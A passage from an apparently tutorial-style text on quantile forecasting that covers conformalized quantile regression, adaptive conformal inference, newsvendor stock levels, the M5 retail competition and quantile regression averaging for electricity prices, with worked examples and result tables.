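Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The original intervals contained only five of the nine outcomes (56%), those with scores of zero or less. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 3, so both ends move out by 3 and an interval of 30 to 60 becomes 27 to 63. If the eighth smallest score had been −1, both ends would have moved in by 1, so CQR can also narrow intervals that are too wide.

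Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 data sets, using 20 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90%. They divided the outcomes in each data set by their mean absolute value, so interval lengths are multiples of that mean.

| Method | Average coverage | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, neural network | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Quantile neural network, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
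| Quantile neural network with CQR | 90.05% | 1.40 |
| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.62% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest with CQR | 90.33% | 1.41 |

CQR gave the shortest intervals, although it trained its models on half as much data as the uncorrected methods. The correction is only part of the reason, because Romano and colleagues also used cross-validation to tune the quantile levels for CQR but kept them at 0.05 and 0.95 for the uncorrected forest. Crossed quantiles also made both neural-network rows worse, and fixing them cut the interval lengths to 1.35 with CQR and 1.41 without. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that CQR typically gave tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression.

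The standard version of CQR controls only the total share of misses, so nearly all of them could be on one side. A shop that cares only about running short should correct only the upper quantile. The score is demand minus the forecast, and for a 0.9-quantile the rank is 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. Romano and colleagues prove that correcting each end separately gives each its own guarantee, but doing so raised the neural network's average interval length from 1.40 to 1.58.

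### Correcting coverage without splitting the data

When there are few cases, holding some back for calibration leaves even fewer for fitting the model. Gibbs and colleagues instead use leave-one-out coverage, the share of observations that fall at or below a quantile line when each is compared with a line fitted to all the others. Computing it directly would take one regression per observation, but they found a way to get it from a single fit.

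The linear program used to fit a quantile regression also produces a number for each observation, called its dual variable. It is τ for an observation above the line, −(1 − τ) for one below it, and a value in between for the few on the line. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, when the fits are unique, an observation would be below the line fitted without it exactly when its dual variable is negative. For the shop's five days with discounts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 euros, the dual variables at τ = 0.75 are −0.15, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.1. Four of the five are negative, so the leave-one-out coverage is 80%.

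The forecaster can then raise the fitting level above the target until the leave-one-out coverage is right. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a shop with ten observations per covariate should fit at about 0.944 to get 90% coverage. With still fewer observations, raising the level is not enough, and Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on large coefficients. They tested this method, and a similar one that shifts the intercept, on crime rates with 400 training cases and on shares of news articles with 200. Both methods and CQR reached the 90% target, while plain quantile regression fell further below it as the number of covariates grew. The two new methods had the shortest intervals, but their theoretical support is weaker because it describes large samples, whereas CQR's guarantee holds for any sample size.

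### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new case's score is no larger than the chosen calibration score. With nine calibration cases there are ten scores, and under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration score if its rank is one of the first eight, which has probability 8/10. In general, the probability is the chosen rank divided by m + 1. Rounding the rank up can only raise the coverage, by at most 1/(m + 1) if no scores tie, though ties can raise it further.

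The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor quantile model, as long as the forecaster fits the model without using the calibration cases. But a poor model's intervals will be wide.

The argument also sets a minimum number of calibration cases. With nine cases, a 95% target requires the score at rank 9.5, rounded up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. A 90% target needs at least 9 cases and a 99% target needs at least 99, which is almost two years of weekly data.

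Some software ignores this minimum. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited 13 packages and found that two popular forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, calibrate on two past errors by default, yet return a finite interval labelled 90%. A new error falls below the larger of two past errors only two times in three, and the measured coverage was 63% to 65%. With 20 errors, coverage rose to 86%, still short of 90% because the libraries also leave out the "+ 1" in the rank. Manokhin is promoting a competing package, but anyone can check this arithmetic, and the basic split conformal routines of four main conformal libraries passed every coverage test.

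Even a correct procedure guarantees coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine independent calibration cases, the true coverage of an 80% interval typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it typically differs by about 1 point.

### Coverage for each covariate value

The guarantee also holds only on average over covariate values. In the larger shop, issuing the same 80% interval every day satisfies the guarantee, even though that interval contains demand on only 64% of busy days.

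CQR reduces this problem if the quantile model is good, but it cannot repair a model that is wrong only for some inputs. Suppose the model's 80% interval is correct on quiet days, at 200 plus or minus 13, but too narrow on busy days, at 200 plus or minus 40. Overall coverage is then about 69%. CQR moves both ends of every interval out by the same amount, and about 7 units brings overall coverage to 80%. Coverage rises from 80% to 95% on quiet days but reaches only 65% on busy ones.

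Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that no method can guarantee exact coverage at every covariate value without assumptions about the distribution. If the covariate is continuous, such as temperature, the forecaster has probably never seen a day with exactly tomorrow's value. Past data then give no information about the spread at that value unless we assume that similar temperatures have similar spreads. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any method with such a guarantee must produce trivial prediction sets, which are useless as forecasts.

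The shop can calibrate a few groups of days separately, such as quiet and busy days, and each group then has its own 80% guarantee if it has enough cases. With 100 calibration days, the shop has only about 14 Saturdays, which is enough for a 90% interval but not a 95% one.

### Time series are not exchangeable

Demand on one day usually resembles demand the day before, and a growing shop's sales rise over time. Neither series is exchangeable, so the proof does not apply. A random split would also let the model train on data from after the calibration days, so forecasters calibrate on the most recent part of the series.

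Split conformal prediction nevertheless often works on time series, and Barber and Pananjady explain why in *Predictive inference for time series* (2025). They measure how much the distribution of the series changes when two blocks of it swap places, after removing a gap between them. For a stationary series (one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time), this change is small if dependence fades across the gap, and they prove that the loss of coverage is then small too.

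In their simulation, each error is the sum of that day's random shock and the shocks of the previous t days. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/m, where m is the number of calibration cases. Earlier theory gave a bound proportional to the square root of this ratio. With dependence lasting 10 days and 1,000 calibration days, and ignoring constants, the simulation result implies a loss of about 1 percentage point, while the earlier bound is about 10.

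This result does not guarantee coverage after a series changes permanently. In simulations from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), most conformal methods had coverage close to their 90% target on stationary series. After an abrupt shift, split conformal prediction's coverage fell to about 84% because the method kept using errors from before the shift.

### Adjusting the level after every outcome

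Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the interval in response to its recent misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed it. The forecaster wants a long-run miss rate of α, such as 0.1, and computes each day's interval with a working miss rate αₜ. After each outcome the working rate changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the working rate can settle only if about one outcome in ten is a miss.

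This is gradient descent on the pinball loss, applied to the miss rate instead of the forecast. The gradient is 1 − α after a miss and −α after a hit. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the pinball loss to extend the method to shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T days is γ times the sum of the (α − missₜ) terms, so that sum cannot be large either. If the working rate starts at α = 0.1, the observed miss rate is within

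(0.9 + γ)/(γT)

of 0.1. With γ = 0.005 this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 days, which is almost no guarantee, and 1.8 points after 10,000 days. A step of 0.05 brings the bound down to 1.9 points after 1,000 days, but three misses in a row from the starting rate would then make the next interval infinitely wide.

In practice the small step did much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 shares and showed four for which a fixed miss rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version performed well on all 12. They also imitated the CQR forecasts of county vote totals that the *Washington Post* made on the night of the 2020 US election. Counties reported roughly from east to west, so the early ones were poor guides to the later ones. Coverage with fixed CQR dropped sharply when reporting moved to a new time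 zone, while coverage with the adaptive version stayed near 90%.

The guarantee depends on allowing infinite intervals, which look like a bug to many programmers. Manokhin found that two libraries, MAPIE and TorchCP, keep the working rate between fixed limits, so a miss near a limit changes the rate by less than it should. On three drifting series with a 10% target, MAPIE's miss rates were 13.7%, 19.8% and 33.4%, against 10.1% without the limits. On independent data the limits made almost no difference, so ordinary software tests would not reveal the fault.

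### Tests on real series

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compares eight ways of putting 90% intervals around ARIMA forecasts. The forecasts extend up to 12 months ahead for more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries.

Five methods reached the target, including adaptive conformal inference and ARIMA's own normal intervals. A simple version of split conformal prediction had the best interval score. It keeps a separate list of errors for each horizon, so the interval for month 12 depends only on past 12-month-ahead errors. The normal intervals came second, and adaptive conformal inference, which reacts to every miss, came third. The best conformal method was therefore only modestly better than the standard method on these data. Monthly series are short, so the adaptive method has few outcomes to learn from.

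Three methods had coverage below 90%. One was statsforecast's conformal option, probably because Sabashvili kept the default settings, which Manokhin found calibrate on two errors. The worst undercoverage came from a method that fits a quantile regression to the forecaster's own recent errors, which brings back the small-sample problem that conformal prediction is meant to solve.

An average close to 90% can also hide periods of poor coverage. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents an R package for these methods, reports 90% intervals for a series from New South Wales. Every method's coverage was close to the target over the whole evaluation period, but rolling coverage over the latest 100 intervals fluctuated appreciably. Some of that is chance, since the coverage of 100 independent intervals has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Larger or longer dips suggest that the series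 has changed, and tracking recent coverage reveals them sooner than checking only the overall average.

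## How do quantile forecasts set stock levels?

A shop whose goods lose most of their value overnight has to order before it knows demand. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and the best order size is a quantile of the demand distribution.

Suppose the shop buys a product for 4 euros, sells it for 10 and gets rid of leftovers for 2. Being one unit short costs it 6 euros of lost profit, and having one unit too many costs it 2 euros. Now add one more unit to an order of q units. If demand is at or below q, which has probability F(q), the extra unit stays on the shelf and costs 2 euros. Otherwise the unit sells and earns 6. Adding it pays as long as

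6 × (1 − F(q)) > 2 × F(q),

which means as long as F(q) is below 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. The shop should therefore order the 0.75-quantile. In general the right level is the critical ratio, the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit too many.

On the five days with demand of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 units, different orders would have had these costs.

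| Daily order | Units left over | Units short | Cost over five days (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 (median) | 30 | 70 | 480 |
| 48 (mean) | 54 | 54 | 432 |
| 50 (0.75-quantile) | 60 | 50 | 420 |
| 69 (0.75-quantile of a fitted normal distribution) | 136 | 31 | 458 |
| 100 (maximum) | 260 | 0 | 520 |

If each unit short costs 6 and each unit left over costs 2, the stock cost is eight times the pinball loss at τ = 0.75, because 6 is 8 × 0.75 and 2 is 8 × 0.25. A quantile regression at the critical ratio, here 0.75, therefore minimises the stock cost, as long as the cost per unit is constant in each direction. Ordering the forecast mean does not minimise this cost, and *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls that approach "fundamentally inconsistent" for this problem.

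A level of 0.75 means the shop has enough stock on at least three days in four. The share of demand it meets can differ from 75%. With an order of 50, the shop would have sold 190 of the 240 units demanded, or 79%.

The right quantile level is much higher for goods that keep. The shop can sell a leftover tin tomorrow, so it costs only a day of storage and tied-up money. If that comes to 5 cents, the critical ratio is 6/6.05, or roughly 0.99, and many forecasting models don't produce a forecast for that quantile.

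### Nurses in an emergency room

With covariates, the shop can fit the order directly instead of forecasting demand first. Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The big data newsvendor*, make the order a weighted sum of covariates and choose the weights that would have cost the least in the past. This is linear quantile regression at the critical ratio, and the u's and v's of its linear program are the units short and the units left over. They also prove that an order that ignores the covariates stays wrong no matter how much data the shop collects. If demand is higher at weekends, a single order for every day is too high on weekdays and too low at weekends.

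Ban and Rudin tested their models on nurse staffing instead of stock. Their data were patient counts recorded every two hours in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital from July 2008 to June 2009. They assumed that the hospital needs one nurse per five patients and that an agency nurse called in at short notice costs 2.5 times as much as a regular one. They therefore set the quantile level at 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and chose staffing six hours ahead. They fitted the models on 16 weeks of data, tuned them on eight more and tested them on a final eight.

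| Method | Average cost | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past quantile for each weekday (benchmark) | 1.523 | – |
| Kernel method, extra covariates | 1.156 | 24.1% |
| Quantile regression with a lasso penalty, extra covariates | 1.174 | 22.9% |
| Least squares, then a normal quantile | 1.279 | 16.0% |
| Plain quantile regression | 1.326 | 12.9% |
| Least squares, then a normal quantile, extra covariates | 12.57 | none |

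The kernel method weights each past case by how similar its covariates are to the new case's, then takes the weighted quantile. A quantile forest also takes a weighted quantile, but its weights come from the leaves that past cases share with the new one. The basic covariates were the weekday, the time of day and recent demand. The extra ones were the average of past demand and the gaps between past values in sorted order. Ban and Rudin put the best saving at £46,555 a year. The kernel method took 0.05 seconds for each decision, against 114 seconds for the penalised quantile regression.

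The savings are probably overstated because the benchmark ignores the time of day, which matters a lot in an emergency room. However, Ban and Rudin say the benchmark reflects how hospitals staff in practice. The test covers eight weeks in one hospital.

The 0.71 level is also open to question. A hospital that is one nurse short pays 2.5 for an agency nurse but saves the 1 it would have paid a regular nurse, so the shortage costs 1.5 more than perfect planning. Calculated as for the shop, the critical ratio is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A level of 0.71 is right only if the shortage does further harm, such as delaying treatment, that costs another 1.

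### Forecast first, or fit the order directly?

A two-step method forecasts the distribution of demand and then reads off the quantile, instead of fitting the order directly. Ban and Rudin's two-step method fitted the mean by least squares and assumed normal errors. With the basic covariates, it saved more than plain quantile regression, and its confidence interval overlapped that of the kernel method. With the extra covariates, its cost rose to eight times the benchmark's. The main advantage of the one-step methods on the hospital data was therefore their reliability when there were many covariates.

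*Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization* (2021) argues against estimating the demand distribution first and then choosing the order, because the estimation step ignores the cost of the order. The model may therefore be accurate where accuracy has little effect on that cost. But if the assumed family of distributions is right, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that the excess cost of both the two-step and integrated methods shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The methods then differ in how fast it shrinks. For normal demand without covariates, the estimated 0.75-quantile has a variance of about 1.86σ²/n if the shop takes it from the sorted data and 1.23σ²/n if it computes the mean plus 0.67 standard deviations, where σ² is the variance of demand and n is the number of observations. Near the best order,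 the excess cost grows with the squared error, so it is about a third lower for the two-step method.

When the assumed distribution family is wrong, more data don't correct the error. For the shop's skewed demand, assuming a normal distribution gives a stock level of 69 units, which would have cost 458 euros instead of 420. *Collective Wisdom* (2025) notes that a planner usually can't tell in advance whether the model is right, and it proposes averaging several ordering rules instead of relying on one.

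Forecasting demand first and then choosing the order also makes it easier to adjust to price changes. If the supplier raises the price from 4 to 5 euros, a shortage costs 5, a leftover costs 3 and the critical ratio falls to 0.625. A shop with a forecast of the whole distribution can read off the 0.625 quantile, while a shop that fitted the order directly has to fit it again.

### The M5 Uncertainty competition

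The M5 competition, held on the data science website Kaggle from March to June 2020, tested quantile forecasts on retail data. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from January 2011 to June 2016, which made 30,490 product-store series. Adding these up by department, category, store and state brought the total to 42,840 series across twelve levels of aggregation.

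Teams in the Uncertainty track submitted nine quantiles between levels 0.005 and 0.995 for every series and each of the next 28 days: the median and both ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. Each entry contained almost 11 million numbers. According to the formula in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023), the scaling by day-to-day changes in sales starts at the first sale, so the empty months before a product's launch don't distort the score. The organisers then weighted the series by their recent sales in dollars.

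The winners, David Lainder and Russell Wolfinger, used boosted trees. Their loss was 0.154, compared with 0.159 for the runner-up and 0.162 for the sixth of 909 entries. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Forecasting with trees* that none of the top teams described any change to the boosting software. The teams focused on covariates, tuning, validation on held-back periods and averaging several models. To get quantiles, they either minimised the pinball loss directly or added past errors to a point forecast. Lainder and Wolfinger (2022) warn in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* that boosted trees overfit easily and are prone to leakage, which means training on information that a forecaster would not have had.

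According to *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021), the winning entries beat the best benchmarks by more than 20%, but the margin was much smaller for the series that matter most to a shop manager. The entry that came sixth overall was the best on individual products in individual stores. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) breaks down its lead over standard methods.

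| Series | Loss | Lead over last week's sales | Lead over exponential smoothing | Lead over ARIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All products, all stores | 0.081 | 56% | 42% | 49% |
| One department in one store | 0.175 | 33% | 15% | 13% |
| One product in one store | 0.264 | 27% | 12% | 13% |

This entry used no machine learning. It gave each product a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts whose variance exceeds their mean. It updated the average by exponential smoothing and multiplied it by factors for the weekday, month and holidays. Averaged over all twelve levels of aggregation, it beat exponential smoothing by 17% at the median and 29% at the 0.995 quantile, so the gains were larger at the high quantiles that planners use.

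Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, tried an even simpler method, which uses the quantiles of each product's past sales on the same weekday as the forecast. It scored 0.310 on individual products in individual stores, so the best entry was only about 15% better than a method that can be run in a spreadsheet. The simple method did badly on the more aggregated series. Kolassa adds that Walmart relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier for simple methods to forecast. More complex models would probably have a larger advantage at a retailer that runs many promotions.

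### Does a better score lower the cost of stock?

The M5 score averages nine quantile levels equally, while a stock decision uses one. In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) produced quantile forecasts for the M5 products with several popular methods and simulated the total cost of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales when each was used to manage stock. The simulation used an order-up-to policy, in which the shop regularly orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on their way, up to a target.

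Forecast accuracy mattered more when holding a unit cost about as much as losing a sale, or more. When lost sales cost more than holding stock, as they usually do for groceries that keep, the most accurate forecasting method was not always the best for the shop. This was especially true for products that sell only on some days and for shops that reorder often and get quick deliveries.

One likely reason is that, at high quantile levels, forecasting too low costs much more than forecasting too high. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a missing unit costs 99 times as much as a surplus one, so the shop needs the 0.99-quantile. Ordering 10 units too many raises the expected cost by 25%, while ordering 10 too few raises it by 111%. A method that consistently forecasts too high can therefore cost less than one with smaller errors in both directions. *Optimising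 forecasting models for inventory planning* accordingly chooses a model's settings by the stock results they produce instead of by forecast error.

These simulated costs depend on the assumed policy and prices, but they are closer to what a shop cares about than a pinball loss averaged over quantile levels the shop never uses.

### Small whole numbers and full cartons

About 73% of the M5 product-store series were intermittent, with many days of no sales. For such products the possible orders are 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, and most changes in the forecast don't change the order. Suppose demand follows a Poisson distribution, a simple model for counts, with an average of 1 unit a day. Demand is then at most 1 unit with probability 0.74 and at most 2 with probability 0.92. At a critical ratio of 0.75 the shop should order 2 units, which covers demand on 92% of days instead of the target 75%. The order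 is 2 for any average between 0.97 and 1.72 units a day, so two forecasts that differ by more than 70% can produce the same order. But lowering the average from 1 to 0.95 halves the order to 1 unit.

The normal distribution suits products with low sales poorly because, as Kolassa points out, its quantiles for them are fractions or even negative numbers. Yet his own count distributions did worse on the M5 products than the ARIMA benchmark, which assumes normal errors. He suspects that following the ups and downs of sales matters more than forecasting in whole numbers.

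Cartons make the steps in stock levels even coarser. Of 929 products at a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, shops could order only 168 singly, and 381 came in cartons of 12. If a shop has no stock and can buy only packs of 8, it will order one pack whether the forecast is 4 or 6. With the count methods and lookups Kolassa tried, between 73% and 90% of the 0.975-quantiles for M5 products were no higher than 6 units. He therefore doubts that small gains in pinball loss save much money in daily store replenishment, except for promotions, whose volumes are larger than a carton. He infers this from the sizes involved and does not simulate the stock levels.

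### Sales are not demand

Shops record sales, and sales stop when the shelf is empty. Statisticians call such data censored. If the small shop had stocked 40 units on each of the five days, its records would show sales of 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40. The 0.75-quantile of those sales is 40, so the shop would go on ordering 40 at a cost of 480 euros, and the recorded quantities would not show that 50 is better. Censoring also biases orders downward, because an order that is too low caps the sales from which the shop computes the next one. An order that is too high lets the shop see demand it would otherwise have missed.

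Powell's 1986 estimator, which Koenker describes for outcomes that cannot fall below zero, also works for a limit from above if the shop knows its stock on each day. Instead of comparing sales with the fitted quantile of demand, it compares them with the smaller of that quantile and the day's stock:

minimise the sum of pinball losses of (sales − min(stock, fitted quantile)).

Only days on which the shop had more than the fitted quantile in stock affect the coefficients. On a day with less stock, raising or lowering the fit slightly leaves the minimum of the stock and the fitted quantile unchanged.

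Stockouts limit which quantiles the method can estimate. With 60 units in stock every day, sales would have been 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the 0.75-quantile would correctly be 50. For the 0.9-quantile, however, every fitted value from 60 upwards has the same loss, so the shop cannot distinguish the true value of 100 from 60 or 1,000. A shop that runs out on a quarter of its days can't learn demand quantiles above about 0.75 without assuming a shape for the tail. It could deliberately overstock on a few randomly chosen days, which costs money but shows how high demand goes.

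The M5 data did not show when a product was out of stock, so de Rezende and colleagues did not model stockouts. A zero in the data can mean that nobody wanted the product or that nobody could buy it. The competition therefore scored forecasts of sales rather than demand, and a retailer that sets stock levels from them will repeat some of its past shortages.

### Demand until the next delivery

For goods that keep, the stock target usually depends on total demand over several days. Suppose a shop orders every Monday and the goods arrive two days later. Monday's order has to last nine days, until the following week's order arrives. The target for stock on hand plus stock on order is a quantile of total demand over those nine days. Adding up the daily quantiles can give a figure that is too high, as in the earlier example of a weekly order, or too low.

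| Product | Level | Sum of nine daily quantiles | Quantile of the nine-day total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast seller, days independent | 0.95 | 1,048 | 949 |
| Fast seller, correlation of 0.3 between any two days | 0.95 | 1,048 | 991 |
| Slow seller | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Slow seller | 0.9 | 9 | 3 |

A fast-selling product has normally distributed daily demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the days are independent, a shop needs a reserve of 49 units above the average of 900 to cover nine days of demand with 95% probability. Adding up the daily 0.95-quantiles would give a reserve of 148. A slow-selling product sells one unit on one day in five and nothing on the others. Its daily 0.75-quantile is zero, so a shop that added up the daily quantiles at that level would never stock it. At the 0.9 level, the same shop would stock three times as much as it needs.

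As with the weekly order, a planner can fit a regression to total demand or simulate demand paths. De Rezende and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths for each product, so a planner could calculate nine-day totals from the same simulation. The M5 competition required only daily quantiles. According to Kolassa, most research on retail stock relies on ad hoc assumptions to aggregate daily forecasts between deliveries.

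The delivery date is often uncertain too. If it has a standard deviation of one day, the standard deviation of the fast seller's demand until delivery rises from 30 units to about 104. For that product, a more punctual supplier would reduce this uncertainty far more than a better demand forecast would.

### The cost of a shortage is a guess

The shop can calculate the cost of a leftover unit from its invoices, but the cost of a missing unit is harder to estimate. The customer may buy a substitute, come back tomorrow, or leave without buying anything and never return, so the true cost can be well below or far above the lost margin of 6 euros.

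Moderate errors in estimating the cost of a shortage add little to the cost of mismatched stock, at least at moderate quantile levels. If demand is normal and the true cost of a shortage is 6 euros, a manager who believes it is 12 orders the 0.86-quantile, which raises the cost of mismatched stock by about 7%. A manager who believes it is 3 orders the 0.6-quantile, which raises it by about 10%.

Many firms set a target, such as having enough stock on 95% of days, instead of estimating what a shortage costs. A 95% target implies that each missing unit costs 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as much as each surplus unit. For the fresh product, where a surplus unit costs 2 euros, the implied shortage cost is 38 euros, but the item earns only 6 euros. For the tin, where a surplus unit costs 5 cents, it is 95 cents, much less than the margin the shop loses. The 95% target is therefore probably too high for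 the fresh product and too low for the tin.

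## How well does quantile regression turn point forecasts into probabilistic ones?

Stock planners need quantiles, but much forecasting software gives only one number for each day. Post-processing converts that number into a probabilistic forecast without changing the software. The forecaster uses past point forecasts and the outcomes that followed to estimate how outcomes spread around the forecasts.

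In quantile regression, the past point forecast becomes the covariate. With one forecasting model, the τ-quantile of the outcome is

β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × point forecast.

This is an ordinary linear quantile regression, so the interval can widen as the forecast rises. The coefficients also correct forecasts that are regularly too high or too low.

Post-processing can use only the information in the point forecast. In the larger shop with quiet and busy days, the correct mean forecast is 200 units every day, so this regression would give the same interval every day, no matter how much past data it was fitted to. To get different intervals for quiet and busy days, the forecaster would have to add the type of day as another covariate.

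### Combining two models

Forecasters often have several models for the same quantity. In quantile regression averaging (QRA), which Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced for electricity prices in 2015, the point forecasts of all the models become covariates. If p₁ to p_M are the forecasts of M models, the τ-quantile is

β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)p₁ + … + β_M(τ)p_M.

Suppose two models, A and B, forecast an electricity price, in euros per megawatt-hour, on 15 past days and produced only three different pairs of forecasts.

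| Forecast of A | Forecast of B | Actual prices on five days | 0.1-quantile | Median | 0.9-quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 44, 48, 50, 53, 56 | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| 50 | 70 | 50, 55, 60, 66, 72 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| 70 | 50 | 56, 58, 60, 61, 64 | 56 | 60 | 64 |

The formula has three coefficients at each level, enough to match the sample quantiles of all three groups exactly. Between the first two rows, B's forecast rises by 20 and the 0.9-quantile by 16, so B's coefficient is 0.8. A's coefficient is 8/20 = 0.4, and the intercept is then −4. The same steps at the other levels give

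- 0.1-quantile: −1 + 0.6A + 0.3B,
- median: 0.5A + 0.5B,
- 0.9-quantile: −4 + 0.4A + 0.8B.

If A forecasts 54 and B forecasts 62 for tomorrow, the median is 58 and the 80% interval runs from 50 to 67.2. If A forecasts 62 and B forecasts 54, the median is still 58, but the interval runs from 52.4 to 64. The first interval is wider because high forecasts from B have preceded more variable prices. Averaging the two forecasts before running the regression would give the same interval in both cases.

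### The 2014 energy forecasting competition

QRA owes much of its reputation to the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014). Hong, Pinson and colleagues count 581 participants from 61 countries across four tracks covering electricity load, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. Over 15 weeks, the organisers released new data and the teams submitted 99 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99, for each hour. The organisers scored these forecasts by their average pinball loss.

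Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) report in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* that the top two teams in the price track both used variants of QRA. Juban, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016), in *A multiple quantile regression approach to the wind, solar, and price tracks*, describe a single quantile regression framework that they applied to three of the competition's tracks.

A competition is a weak test of post-processing alone, because the entries also differed in their underlying point forecasts. Later studies of electricity prices are more informative because they compare QRA with competing methods on the same days. Most of them forecast day-ahead prices, which an auction sets at once for all 24 hours of the next day.

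### Against networks that forecast whole distributions

The main alternative is a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution for each hour. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022) tested such networks on 554 days of German prices up to the end of 2020. The best version used Johnson's SU distribution, whose four parameters set its location, scale, skewness and tail weight. The paper also applied QRA to point forecasts from ordinary neural networks and from LEAR, a linear autoregression with many inputs and a lasso penalty.

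| Method | Average pinball loss | Hours of the day with acceptable 90% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating an earlier day's prices, with past errors added | 3.585 | 23 of 24 |
| QRA on LEAR forecasts | 1.575 | 8 of 24 |
| QRA on point networks | 1.399 | 10 of 24 |
| Distributional networks, average of four | 1.299 | 13 of 24 |

The last column counts the hours for which a statistical test did not reject the stated coverage. The distributional networks had a 7% lower loss than QRA on point networks and 17.5% lower than QRA on LEAR. Much of the second gap arises because LEAR's point forecasts were worse to begin with. Averaging also mattered, since the loss of single distributional networks varied by up to 10% between training runs, and QRA on four point networks generally beat a single distributional network.

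Better point forecasts and a mixture of post-processing methods later reversed the ranking. In *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024) used an improved LEAR model on German and Spanish prices from June 2019 to the end of 2023, which includes the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. They post-processed its forecasts with quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression, which assumes only that a higher point forecast never means a lower quantile. The average of the three distributions beat the distributional networks in both markets. The isotonic method was the most erratic on its own but contributed most to the average, so the result is stronger evidence for combining methods than for quantile regression in particular.

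Other comparisons have no clear winner either. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) presents a method that uses 252 inputs and assumes no particular family of distributions, which improved on QRA and the distributional networks in some periods of German data but not all. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey with its own experiments, compared methods that add uncertainty to an existing model with methods that build it in, and found neither consistently better.

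### British prices in 2025

QRA can also combine quantile forecasts instead of point forecasts. Agrawal and O'Sullivan did this for every hour of 2025 in the British day-ahead market, using forecasts from a recurrent neural network, a quantile regression forest and LEAR with QRA already applied to it. To forecast the 0.95-quantile, for example, they used the three models' 0.95-quantile forecasts as covariates. They re-estimated the coefficients each week from forecasts made since July 2024.

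| Method | CRPS (pounds per megawatt-hour) | Coverage of 90% intervals, all hours | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAR with QRA | 6.52 | 89.3% | 6% |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Recurrent network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 12% |
| QRA over all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 65% |

The combination had the lowest CRPS, and its intervals were almost as narrow as the network's (£32.8 wide on average, against £32.5). The regression gave more weight to the forest at the lowest and highest quantile levels and to the network in the middle. This matches their strengths, because a forest keeps past price spikes in its leaves while the network smooths them out.

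Each of the four methods had overall coverage close to 90%, even though two of them missed nearly all the price spikes. The last column needs careful interpretation because only 52 hours had prices above £200. Even a perfect forecast would cover fewer than 90% of them, because selecting hours for their high prices favours those in which the price left the interval. But the gap between 71% and 12% is far too wide for this selection effect to explain, since both models were tested on the same hours.

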